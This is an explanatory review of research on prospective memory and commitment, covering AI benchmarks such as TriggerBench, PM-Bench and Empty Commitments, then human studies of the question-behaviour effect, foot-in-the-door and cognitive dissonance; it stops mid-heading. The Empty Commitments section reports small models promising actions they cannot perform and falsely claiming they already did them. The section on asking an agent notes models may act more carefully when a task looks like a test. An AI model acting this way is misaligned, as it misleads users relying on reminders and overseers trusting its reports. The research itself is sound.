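GPT-5.2 at high reasoning caught almost every clean cue, but it gave a reminder in 56% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. GPT-4o did so in 17%. Subtracting the rate of unnecessary reminders from the rate of necessary ones gives 42 points for GPT-5.2 and 46 for GPT-4o. This comparison is rough, because only some kinds of scenario have a silent version, but it suggests that much of GPT-5.2's lead on clean cues came from giving more reminders overall. Extra reasoning helped when the cue came with another request, and it hardly changed the rate of unnecessary reminders.

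Zhang and colleagues also tested remembering separately from acting. They gave GPT-4o the same conversations and, in one condition, asked a direct question, such as where the cello was. It answered at least 98% of these questions correctly, even with 100,000 tokens of conversation (a token is a word or part of a word). When it had to raise the matter unprompted, its accuracy fell from above 90% in the shortest conversations to below 40% in the longest. The model could still recall the information, but it often failed to connect the cue to the earlier remark.

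In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed how the user introduced the information. The implicit version only stated a fact. The explicit version also asked for a warning, without saying how or when the occasion would arise. They ran this comparison only on GPT-4.1. In scenarios about keeping track of things like the cello, accuracy on clean cues rose from 57.4% to 100% with the explicit request. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, it rose from 31.5% to 80.6%. However, correct silence in these scenarios fell from 82.4% to 73.2% in the shorter conversations.

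So turning a fact into an intention helps a great deal. But the user did that here by delegating a task, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would have done as well if it had written "I will remind you about the cello" itself.

The wording of the cue also seems to matter. In some scenarios the user states a rule, such as an if-then rule or a ban on doing two things together, and the later message usually repeats words from it. Accuracy in these scenarios stayed around 90% even at 100,000 tokens. In most of the other scenarios, the cue shares no content words with the earlier remark, and accuracy collapsed. This is the closest result in the data to Gollwitzer's claim that choosing a specific situation in advance makes it easier to notice. However, it compares different kinds of scenario rather than vague and specific versions of the "if" in the same plan.

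Shared wording also matters for memory systems that search old conversations for text resembling the latest message. "I've arrived" doesn't resemble a remark about a cello in a trunk, so the search can miss it. GPT-4.1 scored 51.6% overall with such a system, compared with 60.0% when it read the whole conversation. A system that kept a few important facts permanently in the prompt scored 62.3%.

### A simulated week

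An assistant in TriggerBench only has to speak up, but an agent may also have to carry out many tasks at different times and search for the cues. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to study prospective memory in older people and patients. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, picks one of three everyday activities and decides whether any of its delayed tasks is due.

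Some tasks depend on the scene, such as taking an antibiotic at breakfast. Others depend on information the agent sees only if it checks, either the clock or one of ten other channels, such as email or an appointment portal. Some tasks carry over from one day to another, and later messages cancel or reschedule others. The test is easier than real life in one respect, because each step comes with a menu of possible actions and the agent only has to pick the right ones from the decoys.

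The main score, F1, penalizes both missed tasks and false alarms, meaning actions that were not due:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If 10 actions are due over the week and the agent does 7 of them, plus 5 that were not due, it has 7 hits, 5 false alarms and 3 misses. Its score is 14 ÷ (14 + 5 + 3), or 0.64. An agent that did all 10 but added 11 false alarms would score about the same (20 ÷ 31, or 0.65). If the actions involved tablets or bank transfers, the difference between these two agents would matter a great deal.

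Liu and Gabriel compared ways of helping eight models. Without help, the models averaged 60.0%. In one variant, the agent kept a written to-do ledger of up to five items, each with an action, a time or cue, and a status. Of everything in the test, these entries are the most like if-then plans that an agent writes for itself. With the ledger, the average rose to 62.8%, and false alarms over the eight runs fell from 199 to 134. In another variant, the agent could switch on a periodic prompt that suggested channels to check. This gave the highest average, 65.1%, with 178 false alarms.

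Most of the second gain came from one small model. Qwen3-8B rose from 42.0% to 71.9% with the optional prompts, while the other seven models improved by about 1.5 points on average. Without Qwen3-8B, the ledger scores slightly higher than the optional prompts, at 65.0% against 64.1%. Each model went through the same week once in each variant, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Liu and Gabriel's abstract attributes the 65.1% to an agent using GPT-5.4, but their detailed results list that agent at 79.1%.

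More monitoring did not reliably help. When the program sent the prompts automatically every 30 simulated minutes, false alarms rose to 489 and the average score fell to 57.8%. Agents still completed only 15.8% of the tasks that depended on a hidden channel other than the clock. With the ledger, they completed 37.5% of the tasks carried over from an earlier day, compared with 44.6% without it. The five-item limit may have pushed some of those tasks off the list.

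GPT-5.4 is no longer among the newest models, and neither of the later PM-Bench studies described below tested a more recent frontier model, so the scores may well understate what the best agents can now do. However, stronger models would not necessarily be better in every respect. In TriggerBench, GPT-5.2 was far better than GPT-4o at catching cues but much worse at staying silent.

### Promising to act when nothing will run

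PM-Bench gives the agent a turn at every step, whether or not anything is due. An ordinary chatbot gets no such turns. If it tells a user "I'll remind you tomorrow", the model may never run again unless the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for a promise of later action that neither the agent's tools nor the surrounding program can carry out. Such a promise is already empty when the agent makes it, unlike one that the agent could keep but breaks. A checker with a list of the agent's tools can therefore detect an empty commitment from a single turn.

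Tang and colleagues asked models to do 293 things, such as remind the user to pay the rent or send a summary the next morning. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters had no tools and no information about when they would run. They failed in 45.9% of replies. In 37.2% they promised something they couldn't do, and in 8.7% they claimed they had already done it. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4%. It usually told users that it couldn't do what they asked or explained how they could arrange it themselves.

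Both figures need some discounting, because GPT-6.1 Sol judged the replies, including its own, and the checker flagged some small-model replies that human annotators considered harmless. Even if every such disagreement was a false alarm, the small models' failure rate would be at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on the requests. About half came from hand-written templates, which produced failures in 51.7% of replies, compared with 26.2% for requests based on real commands to voice assistants.

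A scheduler, which can restart the agent at a chosen time, lets the agent keep the promise, but only if the model calls it. Adding a scheduler cut the small models' failure rate to 14.8%. Excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time, 7.6% of the promises that needed a scheduler call were made without one, and to the user these look the same as promises that will work.

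Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the small models. The first added plain facts to the prompt, such as that the model runs only when the user sends a message. The second added a "capability card", which instructs the model either to schedule a later action immediately or to say that it can't. The third had the checker inspect each finished reply and return failures to the model for rewriting. The table shows the effect of each fix in percentage points, including the change in refusals of requests that the agent could have fulfilled.

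| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting the replies looks best, but the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results, which favours this fix. Rewriting also never adds the missing scheduler call, so a user who would have received a false promise gets an honest answer but no reminder.

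Facts about the agent's situation made no difference on their own once it had a scheduler. A model can have an accurate description of its situation in the prompt and still not call the scheduler to resume at nine o'clock.

### Keeping the cue and the action as data

Another approach stores the intention outside the conversation, in a structured record that ordinary code can update and check. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, built such a store, the Prospective Intention Store (PIS), for agents that use small language models (SLMs). Each record has a trigger and an action, which are in effect the "if" and the "then" of a plan, and a status of pending, done or cancelled.

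At every step, the model turns any new intentions into records and updates existing records if a message has rescheduled or cancelled the intention. Code then filters out records that can't be due, for example because the time is wrong. The model reviews the remaining records, asks for any hidden channel it needs to check, and selects the actions to carry out. Code compares clock times exactly, while the model judges whether a described event has happened. Once the agent carries out an action, code marks the record as done.

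Bei and colleagues' system, PRO-MEMORY, records an objective, the observations that support it and, if the user gave one, a condition for acting. The model chooses the action only when an opportunity arises. For example, if a user wants colleagues to receive some slides once a manager has approved them, the system stores that goal and decides how to share the slides after the approval arrives. This is less simple than an if-then plan, but it may avoid the rigid responses that Bieleke found in people.

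Both stores substantially raised scores on PM-Bench:

| Model | Store | F1 without store | F1 with store |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | PIS | 67.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | PIS | 57.4% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-E2B | PIS | 4.2% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PRO-MEMORY | 52.2% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | PRO-MEMORY | 45.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | PRO-MEMORY | 47.8% | 70.1% |

DeepSeek-Chat missed none of the seven tasks carried over from an earlier day when it used PIS, and four when it didn't. Ordinary memory systems, which retrieve old notes that resemble the current situation, made it perform worse than having no store, with scores between 46.5% and 58.3%. Such a system may well retrieve a note about calling the insurance desk when the conversation turns to insurance, even if it isn't time to call.

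Zhao and Wu conclude that small models with their store can beat the best published setup for large ones, but this depends on treating 65.1% as the record. Gemma-E2B's 66.2% is remarkable for a model small enough to run on a phone, but it is well below the 79.1% that GPT-5.4 reached in Liu and Gabriel's own results. Both teams also used the single simulated week that Liu and Gabriel released, so their designs may suit that week better than others.

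It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from storing the intention. When Bei and colleagues made PRO-MEMORY discard its pending intentions at each new event, the score fell by only about 2 points on each of the two Claude models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell by 8.45 points when the system read the latest observations instead of the ones linked to each intention. The Claude models also received feedback from the scorer after each simulated day, but feedback can't explain the whole gain, because GPT-4o gained about 22 points without it. These results fit the TriggerBench finding that models mostly have the information but fail to connect it with the moment when it applies.

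A second model can also make the connection for the agent. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), this model follows the agent's work and decides when to send it a reminder. In Bei and colleagues' tests, this method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on PM-Bench to 72.7%, close to PRO-MEMORY's 76.0%.

### Who watches for the cue

In Gollwitzer's account, a person notices the cue and then starts the response. A model can do something partly similar to both steps, as long as it is running and the cue is in its context. It can connect a message with text from thousands of words earlier, more reliably if that text was an explicit request and perhaps if the wording matches. It can then call a tool immediately. Models and people are similar here in what they can do, but none of these experiments shows that the process inside a model resembles the one in people.

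Unlike a person, a model is not in continuous contact with the world, so code has to decide when it runs and what it reads. When an intention is tied to a time, this can be as simple as a scheduled job. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces instructions for agents that recommend scheduled jobs for exact times and one-off reminders, and a regular "heartbeat" for routine checks of sources such as email and the calendar. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a survey of the code behind companion agents, describes how Letta Code stores a prompt and uses a scheduler to start a new turn with it later. Letta Code's instructions tell the agent to schedule such a turn for any commitment that extends beyond the current turn.

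When an agent's intention depends on an event, code can monitor the relevant signal. *HiMe* (2026) describes a health agent that writes its own rules for data from wearable devices, such as a threshold for an unusually fast heart rate. Software checks incoming readings against these rules and starts the model's full analysis only when a rule applies. The model plans and the software detects the cue, whereas a person does both.

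Code can help an agent follow an instruction even while the model is running. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a standing instruction to run tests after every edit. It does so for a few turns and then stops, though the instruction is still in its prompt. To address this, the coding agent OpenDev uses eight detectors to recognize particular situations and insert a short reminder just before the next decision. Its developers found that agents complied more often when the reminder was a user message rather than a system message, though system messages formally rank higher.

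*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) proposes attaching trigger conditions to a coding agent's notes, including conditions on file paths, events and times, and having code check them. If a note said "If a command is about to write to the production server, then I will stop and ask", the code would detect such a command and show the model the plan at that moment, so the model would not have to notice the command itself. The model would still have to follow the plan, unless the code also blocked the command until a person approved it. In that case, the database would be safe even if the agent had never made a plan.

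## The effect of being asked about one's own behaviour

Answering a survey question about what one will do next week takes almost no thought, unlike making a plan. If the answer alone changes what people do, asking is one of the easiest ways to influence them, but it is also a problem for researchers, who ask such questions all the time and usually assume that they have no effect.

Steven Sherman, a psychologist at Indiana University, reported in 1980 that asking people to predict their own behaviour can change it. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes one of his experiments. Some people predicted whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When this group later received a real request, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had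 made no prediction.

Sherman called such errors of prediction "self-erasing". The forecast was 49%, but only 4% of people who weren't asked to predict their behaviour did what was forecast. Among those who were asked, 31% did, which closed 60% of the gap. Under the odds-ratio formula, the difference between the two groups is a d of about 1.3, which is very large for the effect of one question. The effect reversed for a socially undesirable behaviour. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) reports that 40% of the people who had predicted their behaviour did it, compared with 68% of the others.

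### Voters and car buyers

Greenwald and his students tried the technique on elections, where public records show who voted. The night before the 1984 presidential election, they phoned 60 registered students at Ohio State University. They asked a randomly chosen 32 whether they expected to vote, and all 32 said yes. County records showed that 26 of them (81%) voted, compared with 16 of the 28 students who weren't asked (57%).

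The study became famous for its 24-point difference, but with a sample of only 60, a standard calculation shows that the data are compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about 1 to 47 points. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged that the result was not significant at the usual threshold after a common correction for small samples. Their companion experiment, on 62 students who had not yet registered to vote, found a difference of about 10 points that could easily have been chance. The callers also asked everyone who said they expected to vote to give their most important reason, and giving a reason may have affected turnout more than making the prediction did.

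Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the voting study with people more representative of the American electorate. J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, summarizes the design in *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Interviewers phoned voters in a New England town just before the presidential primary of March 2000 and drew cards to decide what to ask each person. One group predicted whether they would vote, another gave a reason for voting, a third did both, and a control group answered only two demographic questions. Turnout did not differ significantly between the groups.

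*Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2010) reports that the replication's sample was nearly ten times the size of the original. If that means about 600 people, or 150 in each group, chance could easily produce an 11-point gap between two groups. The replication could therefore have missed a small effect, but it should have detected one of 24 points.

Nickerson and Rogers's trial, the Pennsylvania test of voting plans, was better able to detect a small effect. They assigned 19,411 people to a call that reminded them of the election and asked whether they intended to vote, but didn't ask about a plan. Turnout was 43.4% in this group and 42.9% among people assigned to no call. For those who took the call, the estimated effect was 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 5.

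The planning call raised turnout by 4.1 points. The reminder doesn't explain this increase, because a call with only the reminder had no effect. Some of the increase might come from the question, which the planning call also included. Nickerson and Rogers say their results were not precise enough to separate the effect of the question from the effect of planning.

Marketing researchers are particularly interested in this effect because they often ask people what they intend to buy. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (1993), Morwitz and two colleagues tested whether asking changes what people buy. According to Morwitz and Fitzsimons in *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, people who answered a general question such as "How likely are you to purchase an automobile?" went on to buy significantly more cars, and the same was true of personal computers. Asking the same person repeatedly could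 raise or lower the chance of a purchase, depending on whether that person thought favourably of the product.

A 1996 follow-up found that the general question also affected which brand people chose, although it mentioned no brand. People who already used a brand became more likely to buy it again, and first-time buyers became more likely to choose one of the most popular brands.

### Why the averages differ

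Four meta-analyses give quite different averages for the question-behaviour effect. (Wilding and colleagues report the average from Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, in *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*.)

| Analysis | Tests | Average effect | After trim-and-fill | Strictest subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 | 0.28 | – | – |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 | 0.24 | 0.15 | – |
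| Wilding and colleagues | 94 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 (low risk of bias) |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 | 0.06 | – | −0.02 (preregistered) |

If half of a comparison group would act anyway, an effect of 0.24 raises the share who act to about 61%, and one of 0.06 raises it to about 53%.

Some of the gap comes from what the reviewers chose to include. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled only published studies that asked about intentions or predictions. Wilding and colleagues also included unpublished work and questions about satisfaction or past behaviour. Questions about behaviour had an average effect of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for predictions. Leaving out unpublished work can't fully explain the gap, since Spangenberg and colleagues included some and still got the highest average.

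Wood and colleagues' earlier analysis also had a larger share of laboratory tests, about 38% against 20% in Wilding and colleagues'. Its average effect was 0.38 in laboratory tests and 0.17 in field tests. Nearly all of the laboratory tests measured behaviour immediately after the question, when participants could still remember their answers and may have felt that the experimenter expected them to be consistent.

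Random assignment seems to explain most of the remaining difference. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, included only randomized trials with health-related outcomes and found an average effect of 0.06 across 104,388 people. Wilding and colleagues found an average of 0.07 in their 22 randomized trials and 0.20 in 64 trials without random assignment.

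Even a randomized trial can overstate the effect of asking questions if researchers count only the people who answer. Someone who returns a questionnaire about cancer screening is probably more likely than average to go for screening anyway. In the seven studies in Wilding and colleagues' analysis that reported both figures, the effect was 0.42 among people who completed the study's measures and 0.08 among everyone assigned to receive the questions.

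Reviewers also rate each study's risk of bias, for example by checking whether staff could predict which group a participant would be in and whether results are missing. Wilding and colleagues found an effect of 0.07 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.20 in the rest. Miles and colleagues did not see this pattern in the randomized trials they reviewed, where the effect was 0.07 in low-risk trials and 0.03 in high-risk ones.

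The effect differed more clearly between preregistered trials and the rest. It was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04) in the six trials that had published a protocol in advance, which included 59,053 people in total, and 0.09 in the other 37. Given this difference and the statistical signs of publication bias that Miles and colleagues also found, the effect may exist mainly because null results went unpublished.

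However, the six trials tested only a few behaviours, such as bowel cancer screening, drinking and registering as an organ donor. They don't show whether a question can get people to floss, the behaviour for which both Wilding and colleagues and Miles and colleagues found the largest effects (0.61 and 0.50). The evidence on flossing is also thin, since Miles and colleagues' figure comes from two studies with 157 people in total.

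Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably genuine but small and inconsistent. For behaviours with real consequences, it seems most reasonable to expect an effect between zero and about 0.07. The results for voting fit this range, since the average effect over eight tests was 0.06 and not significantly different from zero.

### Four explanations

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why asking people about a behaviour might change it. One is attitude accessibility. A question about giving blood brings to mind a person's attitude towards it, which then has more influence on what she does. The question should therefore make people who like the idea donate more often and people who dislike it donate less often.

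Morwitz and Fitzsimons offered 285 students a choice of five Canadian candy bars not sold in the United States. The students read ratings of the bars and wrote a sentence or two about why they liked or disliked a particular one. Some also answered a general question about how likely they would be to try a Canadian candy bar. These students were more likely than the others to choose a bar if they had a favourable attitude towards it fresh in mind, and less likely if the attitude was unfavourable. But it is hard to see how an attitude being fresh in mind could explain the effects on blood donation that one team observed 6 and 12 months after asking people a question.

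Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are said to feel when their acts conflict with their beliefs. On this account, a question about giving blood reminds someone that she ought to give blood and hasn't, and giving blood relieves the discomfort. Dissonance theory predicts that paying people to answer removes the effect, because it gives them a reason for having answered that has nothing to do with their beliefs. Wilding and colleagues describe a then-unpublished study that supports this. Of people who received a questionnaire about bowel screening, 97.8% returned their screening kit, compared with 94.5% of those who received an unrelated questionnaire and 94.3% of those who were offered £5 to complete the screening questionnaire. This evidence is indirect, and Wilding and colleagues knew of no published study that had measured the discomfort itself and tested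 whether it produced the effect.

Sherman explained the effect as behavioural simulation. To predict an act, a person imagines doing it, and the imagined sequence comes back to her when she has the chance to act. A related explanation, processing fluency, is that answering the question lets her practise the thinking she will later use to decide. The decision then comes more easily, and she mistakes this ease for a wish to act.

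Wood and colleagues tested all four explanations by checking whether the effect was larger in the studies where each explanation says it should be.

| Explanation | Should make the effect larger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude accessibility | Favourable attitudes, with more people answering | Slightly larger, but not after allowing for other differences |
| Cognitive dissonance | More discomfort at not acting as predicted | No clear relation |
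| Behavioural simulation | A behaviour that is easier to imagine | Smaller |
| Processing fluency | A closer match between question and behaviour | No clear relation |

They found little support for any of the four explanations, but the test was weak. Most of the studies hadn't measured attitudes or discomfort, so raters estimated what a typical participant would have thought or felt. The studies also differed in many other ways. And if much of the variation in results comes from bias, even a correct explanation would poorly predict which studies found large effects.

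Spangenberg and colleagues were more positive, reporting varying degrees of support for mechanisms based on attitudes, consistency, fluency and motivation. When Wilding and colleagues reanalysed the data from Wood and colleagues, they found smaller effects where raters expected more discomfort, the opposite of what we would expect if dissonance caused the effect. They suggest that dissonance matters only in combination with other factors, such as the difficulty of the behaviour. They formed this idea after seeing the data, so it needs a new test.

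### Asking an agent

If a user asks a coding agent "Will you follow the policy on the production database?", the question and the agent's answer stay in its context unless compaction removes them. The exchange could make the agent more likely to follow the policy simply because it mentions the policy again, closer to when the agent has to apply it.

A researcher could test whether asking has this effect by running the same tasks many times and asking the question in a randomly chosen half of the runs. Two more groups would help explain any difference. In one, the user would restate the policy without asking anything, like the Pennsylvania callers who only reminded people about the election. In the other, the user would ask an unrelated question, as the New England interviewers did. If restating the policy works as well as asking about it, the agent's answer has probably added nothing.

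A question about a policy might also make the task look like a test, and a model might be more careful for that reason. Asking about a different policy in some runs would help check this.

Comparing an agent's answers with its later acts measures how accurately the model predicts its own behaviour, not whether asking changed that behaviour. Suppose an agent says it will follow the policy in all of 100 runs and does so in 90. Its predictions are 90% accurate, however it behaves when it isn't asked. If it also follows the policy in 90 of 100 runs without the question, asking made no difference. If it does so in only 60, asking raised compliance by 30 percentage points.

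Asking people what they will do can also make their predictions more accurate. All 32 of the Ohio students predicted that they would vote, and 81% did. If the question really raised turnout from 57%, much of that accuracy came from asking. MarketingProfs describes a similar result in studies of grocery, car and computer purchases. The correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% greater among surveyed consumers than among similar consumers who weren't surveyed, whose intentions the researchers estimated.

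This problem is hard to avoid with people, since they may remember their predictions. With an AI agent, a researcher can copy the conversation just before the question, ask the question in one copy and let the other continue without it. The researcher can then measure the accuracy of the agent's prediction, without any influence from asking, by comparing it with what the agent does in the copy without the question. Comparing the agent's behaviour in the two copies shows the effect of asking. Because an agent's output can vary from run to run, the researcher would need to repeat this many times.

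Comparing runs where the agent answers "yes" with runs where it answers "no" is a poor way to estimate the effect, because whatever leads the model to say "yes" may also lead it to follow the policy. Similarly, people who return a screening questionnaire may already be more likely to go for screening.

The human results also suggest how large a test should be. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold, a common rule of thumb is:

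runs per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.24 requires about 280 runs in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.06 requires about 4,400. That many runs may be feasible with an agent, but they should cover many tasks and policies. Otherwise, a precise result might apply only to one policy on one database.

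## Consistency with earlier acts in people

Someone who signs a petition for safer driving may later agree more readily to have a safe-driving billboard on her lawn, in keeping with her earlier act. Psychologists have looked for such commitment-consistency effects since the 1950s. Some of their experiments measure whether people agree to a second request, and others measure whether people's attitudes shift to fit what they have just done.

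### Small requests before large ones

In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) tested the old sales advice to get a foot in the door before asking for anything big. In their first experiment, a man claiming to represent a consumer group phoned women in Palo Alto, California. He asked each woman to let five or six men spend about two hours in her home, going through the cupboards to list every household product she owned. He had also called some of the women three days earlier.

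| Earlier call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Answered eight questions about soap | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer questions, but he didn't ask them | 33.3% |
| Heard about the group, with no request | 27.8% |
| None | 22.2% |

Each group had 36 women. The 31-point gap between the top and bottom rows is unlikely to be chance, though by a standard calculation the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 to 52 points. The 11-point gap between the women who had only agreed to answer questions and those who had no earlier call could easily be chance. The experiment therefore showed a clear effect on later behaviour from doing a small favour, but not from merely agreeing to do one.

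In the second experiment, the researchers went door to door and asked people either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Of the people who had no earlier visit, 16.7% agreed, compared with 76.0% of those who had already accepted a small sign about safe driving. In each of the other three groups, between 47% and 48% agreed, including the group first asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful.

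That last result is the most interesting, because signing a petition about scenery doesn't commit anyone to a view on road safety. Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing to the first request leads people to see themselves as people who support good causes and do what strangers ask.

Later research found a much smaller effect. Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the experiments in 1983 and found a small average effect that varied widely. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. A year later, James Dillard and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.17 (d ≈ 0.35) between receiving the first request and agreeing to the second, even under the most favourable conditions. An effect of that size would raise agreement from 22%, the rate among women who had no earlier call, to about 35%, not 53%.

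The variation in the foot-in-the-door effect matters as much as its average size. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) argues that a small first request can set off six processes that affect whether a person agrees to a later one. She may become more likely to agree because she infers from her own act that she is helpful (self-perception), wants to be consistent, or feels committed to the cause. She may also resent the pressure and resist it (reactance). Learning how other people respond (conformity) can make her more or less likely to agree, and so can her explanation of why she agreed the first time (attribution). For example, if someone pays her to sign a petition, she has less reason to conclude that she cares about the subject.

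Burger's review found that the foot-in-the-door effect tends to be larger when people carry out the first request, when that request involves them more than trivially, when somebody tells them they are helpful, and when the second request continues the first. Burger's account involves six processes and can explain nearly any result after the fact, so it is more useful when it predicts that the effect will fail.

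Agreeing to a small request can make people less likely to agree to a larger one. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made a large request to people who had agreed to a small one either moments before or two days earlier. The second request came from either the same person or someone new. In three of the four combinations, more people agreed than in a comparison group that heard only the large request. Fewer agreed when the same person asked again immediately, perhaps because they felt they had done their share or that the requester was taking advantage of them. A simple drive for consistency can't explain this drop, since the earlier act had only just happened and was presumably still fresh in mind.

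Other experiments tested the idea that people revise their view of themselves. If agreeing to a request makes people think they are helpful, refusing one should make them think they aren't. *To comply or not comply*, a 1975 field experiment, tested this with telephone surveys. Callers first asked 30 people to answer eight questions, which hardly anybody refuses, and another 32 to answer fifty, which was enough to ensure that they refused. A different organization then asked both groups to answer thirty questions. About 52% agreed after the small request and 22% after the large one, compared with 33% of people who had received neither. The pattern fits the theory, but groups of about 30 are too small to measure either shift precisely.

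A person's view of herself also has to be fairly definite to guide her. In Burger and Guadagno (2003), *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, some undergraduates signed a letter asking the president to help the homeless. A few days later, a caller asked them to take part in a food drive. Signing the letter made students more likely to help if they scored high on self-concept clarity, meaning their beliefs about themselves were clear and stable. Students with low scores did not show the usual effect.

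### Raising the price after someone agrees

In the low-ball technique, the requester gets someone to agree to a request and then reveals a drawback to it, rather than following up with a bigger request. A car dealer might offer a good price, wait for the customer to decide to buy, and then raise the price, claiming a mistake in the figures.

Robert Cialdini and three colleagues tested this in 1978 by asking students to take part in a psychology experiment that began at 7 am. They told one group the time at the start, and 31% agreed to come. They low-balled the other group by telling them the time only after they had said yes, and 56% still agreed. The next morning, 53% of the low-balled group and 24% of the other group showed up.

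Both groups knew the full cost when they gave their final answer, so the earlier "yes" seems to have mattered. But it may have mattered because of the person who heard it. In 1981, Jerry Burger and Richard Petty found that the technique worked only when the same person presented both the original and the costlier version. They concluded that people feel an unmet obligation to the requester, more than an attachment to the task. This may also explain why the same requester helps here and can hurt with the foot-in-the-door technique. Someone who has already answered eight questions has done what she promised, whereas the student who agreed to come to an experiment still owes a visit. (Commitments before an audience raise further issues, since other people can hold the speaker to them.)

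### Three explanations of a one-dollar lie

In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith ran the most famous experiment on consistency. They had male students at Stanford University spend an hour on deliberately dull work. For half an hour the students filled a tray with spools, emptied it and filled it again. For the other half they turned 48 wooden pegs, a quarter-turn at a time. Afterwards, the experimenter offered some of them money to tell the next participant that the task had been fun. One group received $1 and another $20, which was a large sum for a student at the time.

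Everyone later rated how enjoyable the task had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who told no lie, −0.05 among those who lied for $20, and +1.35 among those who lied for $1. With only 20 people in each group, the difference between the two paid groups just reached statistical significance, with a d of about 0.7. The result surprised many psychologists, who would have expected the larger payment to change ratings more.

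Two years earlier, Festinger had proposed his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. A student who has just called the boring pegs fun wants to get rid of that discomfort. Being paid $20 justifies the lie, but being paid $1 barely does. Since the student paid $1 can't take back what he said either, his easiest way to feel better is to decide that the task wasn't so bad. The theory therefore requires a person who can notice a conflict and be uncomfortable about it.

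Elliot Aronson, who studied with Festinger, thought this explanation identified the wrong conflict. On his account, the student is bothered because he thinks of himself as honest but has misled a stranger. If he decides that the task was fun, his statement becomes true, or nearly so, and he can keep his good opinion of himself. Dissonance then requires a self-concept that includes standards and an act that threatens it, so a man who is proud of being a con artist should feel none after misleading someone.

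Daryl Bem explained the same result without appealing to discomfort. His self-perception theory holds that people often learn about their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they do and in what circumstances. An outsider who hears a man praise a task for $20 will attribute the praise to the money, but will conclude that he probably means it if he was paid only $1. Bem argued that the student draws the same conclusion about himself. In 1967 he described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them to guess a student's rating, and their guesses followed the same pattern as the real ratings. His theory requires only a record of one's acts and circumstances, some way of drawing inferences from it, and no strong memory of having felt otherwise.

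| Theory | Why the $1 student rates the task higher | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | It relieves the discomfort of a conflict | Blaming the discomfort on something else |
| Self-consistency | It protects his view of himself as honest | Not expecting himself to be honest |
| Self-perception | He infers his attitude from what he said | Clear knowledge of his own attitude |

The 1959 results fit all three accounts, so researchers had to look for cases where the predictions differ. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a harmless pill and then had them write an essay against their own opinion. The students who expected the pill to make them tense hardly changed their attitudes. This makes sense if attitude change depends on discomfort, because they could blame the discomfort on the pill. Bem's theory doesn't involve discomfort, so it doesn't explain why the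 pill should matter.

Claude Steele and Thomas Liu tested the role of the self in 1983 by having students write an essay against their own views, then letting some of them affirm an unrelated value they cared about. Those students changed their attitudes less than the others did. Because the conflict between essay and opinion remained, the result fits a theory about protecting one's self-image better than it fits Festinger's version. But it doesn't establish Aronson's version. He expects people with high self-esteem to change most, because they have the most to live up to, while Steele's theory implies that they should change least, because they have other virtues to draw on. Experiments have supported each prediction.

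In 1977, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed as a compromise that Bem's theory may be right when an act is only a little more extreme than the person's existing opinion, and Festinger's when the act contradicts it. By this rule, Bem's theory fits most cases of the foot-in-the-door effect, since few people who sign a petition for safer driving feel any conflict about it. Festinger's or Aronson's theory better explains what happens when people tell a stranger that peg-turning is fun.

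But all of these tests were very small. According to the survey of earlier research in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), the pill experiment averaged 10 people per group, the 1977 experiment averaged 8, and one of the two affirmation experiments had 6. With groups that small, researchers can't distinguish between three theories with much confidence, and they may not even be able to establish that there is an effect to explain.

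### An essay in favour of higher fees

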